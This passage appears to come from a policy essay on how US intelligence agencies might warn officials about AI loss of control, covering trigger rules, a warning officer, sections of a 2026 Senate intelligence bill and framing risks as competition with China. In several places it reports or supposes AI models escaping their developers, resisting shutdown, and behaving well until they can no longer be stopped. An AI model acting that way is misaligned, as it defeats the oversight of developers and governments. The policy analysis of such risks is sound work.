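The main difficulty is that the evidence comes from the companies. A developer who knows a report will bring a pause has a reason not to look closely, or to describe an escape as a routine software fault. The rule could reward prompt reporting with a shorter pause and penalise concealment, but CAISI would still need access to find out what a company had concealed.

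Triggers also bind officials less than they appear to. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI within hours of taking office, and a president could cancel a trigger just as quickly unless Congress had put it into law. A law would last longer but would be slower to correct if the chosen sign proved wrong. A reasonable compromise would let the president override the response but require the reasons to be sent to Congress, so that there would be a record whenever a president ignored a warning.

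### A named warning officer

The former Defense Intelligence Agency officer who wrote about Ukraine in The Cipher Brief thinks warnings fail because nobody is responsible for turning them into decisions. A warning officer for AI would take on that job by collecting warnings from analysts, testing institutes and companies, bringing the serious ones to an official with authority, and recording the answer. The official might have ten days to act, reject the warning with reasons, or ask a specific question. An unreceptive official could still say no, but a later inquiry could use the record to find exactly where the warning stopped.

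One of the two possible models in the Senate bill is the China-Taiwan Strategic Warning Task Force. Under section 611, it would develop a common set of signs that China was preparing to attack. It would have up to 25 staff, meet at least quarterly and close after five years. But every member named in the bill comes from the intelligence side of government, so the task force would include nobody who would have to respond to a warning. An AI version would need CAISI, for its technical knowledge, and officials who can issue orders.

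Section 606 would put a counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department, near its leaders' offices. The office's director would have to ensure relevant intelligence reached the right people "without delay". This looks promising for AI because the department licenses chip exports and houses CAISI, so its secretary controls some of the available responses to a warning. Such an office might also have left a clearer record of what Lutnick was told about the targeting of Nvidia's chief executive. But it would deal mainly with foreign spies, and the director of national intelligence would have until January 2028 to try to set it up. Senator Ron Wyden calls it a "wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion" of the intelligence agencies.

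An AI warning officer would also need some independence. Clayton runs both the intelligence agencies and the White House task force on AI, so Clayton could stop any warning from an officer who reported to no one else. Giving the officer a right to inform the congressional intelligence committees would reduce that risk.

### What three sections of the Senate bill would do

As far as the public record shows, none of the bill had become law by mid-November 2026. On 20 July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version, which would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The two chambers would have to agree on one text.

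Congress passed each of the last four intelligence acts as part of a larger defence bill. The House passed the most recent on 10 December 2025 (House Intelligence Committee, *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2025). This year's defence bill has had a harder time. The House passed it by only 216 votes to 212 in July, Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. In mid-November, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* still cited it as a bill, by its Senate number. If Congress doesn't pass the intelligence bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

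Section 603 would turn the agencies' analytic standards into law. Analysts would have to use the standard terms for likelihood, explain changes from earlier judgements, note serious disagreements between agencies, and identify signs that would change their minds. They would also have to deliver each product in time for readers to act on it. If the agencies had followed these rules in March 2026, their passage on AI would have been much more useful.

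But ODNI's directive already contains most of these rules, and the agencies published the passage anyway. A law would be harder for a future director to rewrite, and members of Congress could cite it when they asked why an assessment gave no odds. The bill would make agency heads measure how well analysts follow the standards, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the analysts' forecasts came true. Section 616 would also delete two parts of an existing law that deal with training and reporting on the same standards. The committee lists them among requirements it considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative.

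Section 701 would improve warnings to companies. For three years, the NSA's AI Security Center would share intelligence with AI developers about foreign spying, theft, sabotage and misuse of their models. The center could not exclude a company because of its political views, which is a useful protection after the quarrel with Anthropic. However, only companies that serve the military or the intelligence agencies would qualify, so the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk might still exclude it.

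The programme would do little about loss of control, because companies could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity and the programme could not set standards for how they develop AI. It might help most through regular meetings, which could build relationships before an emergency. Meyer found that officials listen more to people they already know and trust. A developer who has spent a year discussing Chinese hackers with the NSA might find it easier to report a model that has escaped.

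Section 709 comes closest to requiring a warning before a decision. It would require the director of national intelligence to send the president and the intelligence committees a written analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The committee knew of no formal mechanism that guaranteed such an analysis. If this had been law in 2025, the committees would have received an analysis with an unclassified main text before Nvidia could ship the H200 to China, though the president could still have approved the sale.

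The section makes no exception for small or routine exports, so analysts might have to write so many assessments that nobody would read them. Each assessment must cover whether the export would strengthen American "dominance" in AI and whether the technology might reach China or Russia, but not whether the buyer could keep a powerful model under control. The section also requires an assessment at least 90 days before the United States joins any AI agreement with a foreign government. This would include a safety agreement with China or Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, and the delay could be serious if the danger were growing quickly.

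### Should analysts present AI risk as a matter of competition?

Tying a warning to what policymakers already care about works. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, described its bill as having "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race", so people can get that committee's attention by connecting their warnings to the race. One of Meyer's most successful warners tied human suffering to the next election, which did not make the suffering any less real.

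Competition is also an accurate description of some AI risks. If Chinese hackers steal a model, a warning that left out China would be misleading. Even an accident can affect competition, because a laboratory that loses control of its best model may also lose its lead.

A warning that AI is dangerous because of China can win attention for the wrong policy, because the description of a danger suggests the remedy. Officials who hear it will guard the laboratories, restrict chips or build faster. None of these measures stops an American model from resisting its own developers, and building faster may make that more likely. Chinese officials will also read the warning, and can use it to argue for speeding up their own work.

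A warning based on competition also depends on the rivalry continuing. If the United States gained a lead of several years or signed a broad agreement with China, officials might reasonably conclude that the danger had passed, even though the models in American laboratories would be no safer.

One way to decide how much a warning should emphasise competition with a rival is to check whether it makes sense without the rival. A warning about Chinese theft makes no sense without China, so competition should be central to it. A warning that a model may resist shutdown still makes sense without China, so it should mention China only as a complication, for instance because Chinese developers may not slow down if American ones do.

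A more attractive compromise is to argue that a model nobody can control gives no one an advantage. Trump's June memorandum already requires military and intelligence systems to be controllable, so this argument fits an existing aim without calling for more speed. But it works best for systems already in use, because a company could make a reliable product for soldiers while taking serious risks with the next model in its laboratory. The argument also fails with officials who think the lead is worth the danger, as some practitioners in IST's survey did. For them, more talk of competition would only make caution look like a greater disadvantage.

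On balance, analysts should not present loss of control as a problem of competition. Avoiding that framing would probably get them less attention, which is a real drawback, but attention is of little use if it leads officials to increase the risk. Campaigners and former officials such as Mark Beall are freer to start with competition and then turn to loss of control, because nobody relies on them for a neutral estimate.

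### Campaigning and crying wolf

Section 603 might settle part of this question by law, because it would bar any intelligence product from being "distorted by, or shaped for, advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". An analyst who presented an accident as a Chinese threat to please a committee would arguably break that rule.

The broader objection is that analysts should not campaign at all. Officials listen to them partly because they don't promote policies. If they began to, they would lose that advantage, and their warnings would compete on equal terms with those of AI companies and pressure groups.

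Analysts can help officials choose between measures, without telling them what to value, by forecasting what each measure would do. For example, an analyst could say that pausing a model would reduce the chance of another escape this year from about 20% to about 10%. An opponent of the pause could also use that forecast, whereas saying that the government should pause the model is advocacy. Such forecasts would be hard to make, and analysts would need CAISI's help with them.

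Another objection is that frequent warnings wear out trust. Honest analysts can suffer from this even when their odds are right. Suppose a warning officer issues one warning a month, each about a separate event with a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none of the twelve events happens is

$$0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$$

The officer could be perfectly accurate and still have a better than even chance of looking wrong for a whole year. By then, officials might have stopped reading the warnings. Issuing fewer would help, but the officer might then hold back the one that mattered.

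A better approach is for intelligence officers to attach odds to every warning and publish how accurate those odds prove to be, at least to the officials who receive the warnings. Over several years, about one in twenty of an officer's 5% warnings should come true. If none did, officials would have good reason to trust that officer less. Requesting small responses also helps, because people tire of warnings more slowly if they have to check a system each time than if they have to shut it down.

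### Waiting for a small disaster

Some people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", an incident bad enough to persuade governments to act but small enough to recover from. Past cases offer some support for this. The nerve gas attack in Tokyo made Clinton's officials more willing to prepare for a biological attack, and memories of Kosovo helped persuade European governments to act early in Macedonia.

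AI has already had several such incidents, with mixed effects. After OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, the companies signed voluntary pledges and Clayton's task force ordered a report. Years of argument had achieved less, but two months after the escape the president was still calling the danger a hoax. Nobody had died, and an official who doubted the danger could see the incident as a security fault that the company had found and disclosed.

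A larger incident might be equally ambiguous. Officials tend to repair the fault they can see, as they did with Fable, where a new filter settled the immediate dispute. People can also get used to repeated small incidents, as they did to false signs of an attack before Pearl Harbor. Even a huge disaster may not hold attention for long, as COVID-19 showed.

The greatest weakness of waiting for a small disaster before acting is that the first clear failure a government sees may be a severe one. A model capable of causing a serious loss of control might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, or a company might not disclose the early signs. The practitioners in IST's survey were evenly split on whether to expect reliable warning signs.

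Preparation improves the odds of learning from whatever happens. In 1998 outside experts were ready to propose a stockpile, so the government could act on its new concern. An AI incident would be more useful if officials had already agreed on a pause, on who would investigate and on how the pause would end.

Governments can also get some of the evidence without a disaster. Section 703 of the Senate bill would require the intelligence agencies to track security incidents involving their own AI systems, and to consider rules for logging what AI agents do on their networks and reversing unauthorised actions. Analysts have clear authority to study those systems, even if they can't look inside a company. Exercises can also substitute for a disaster. One helped prompt the biological defences of 1998, though the pandemic exercise before the 2017 inauguration did not prevent later cuts.
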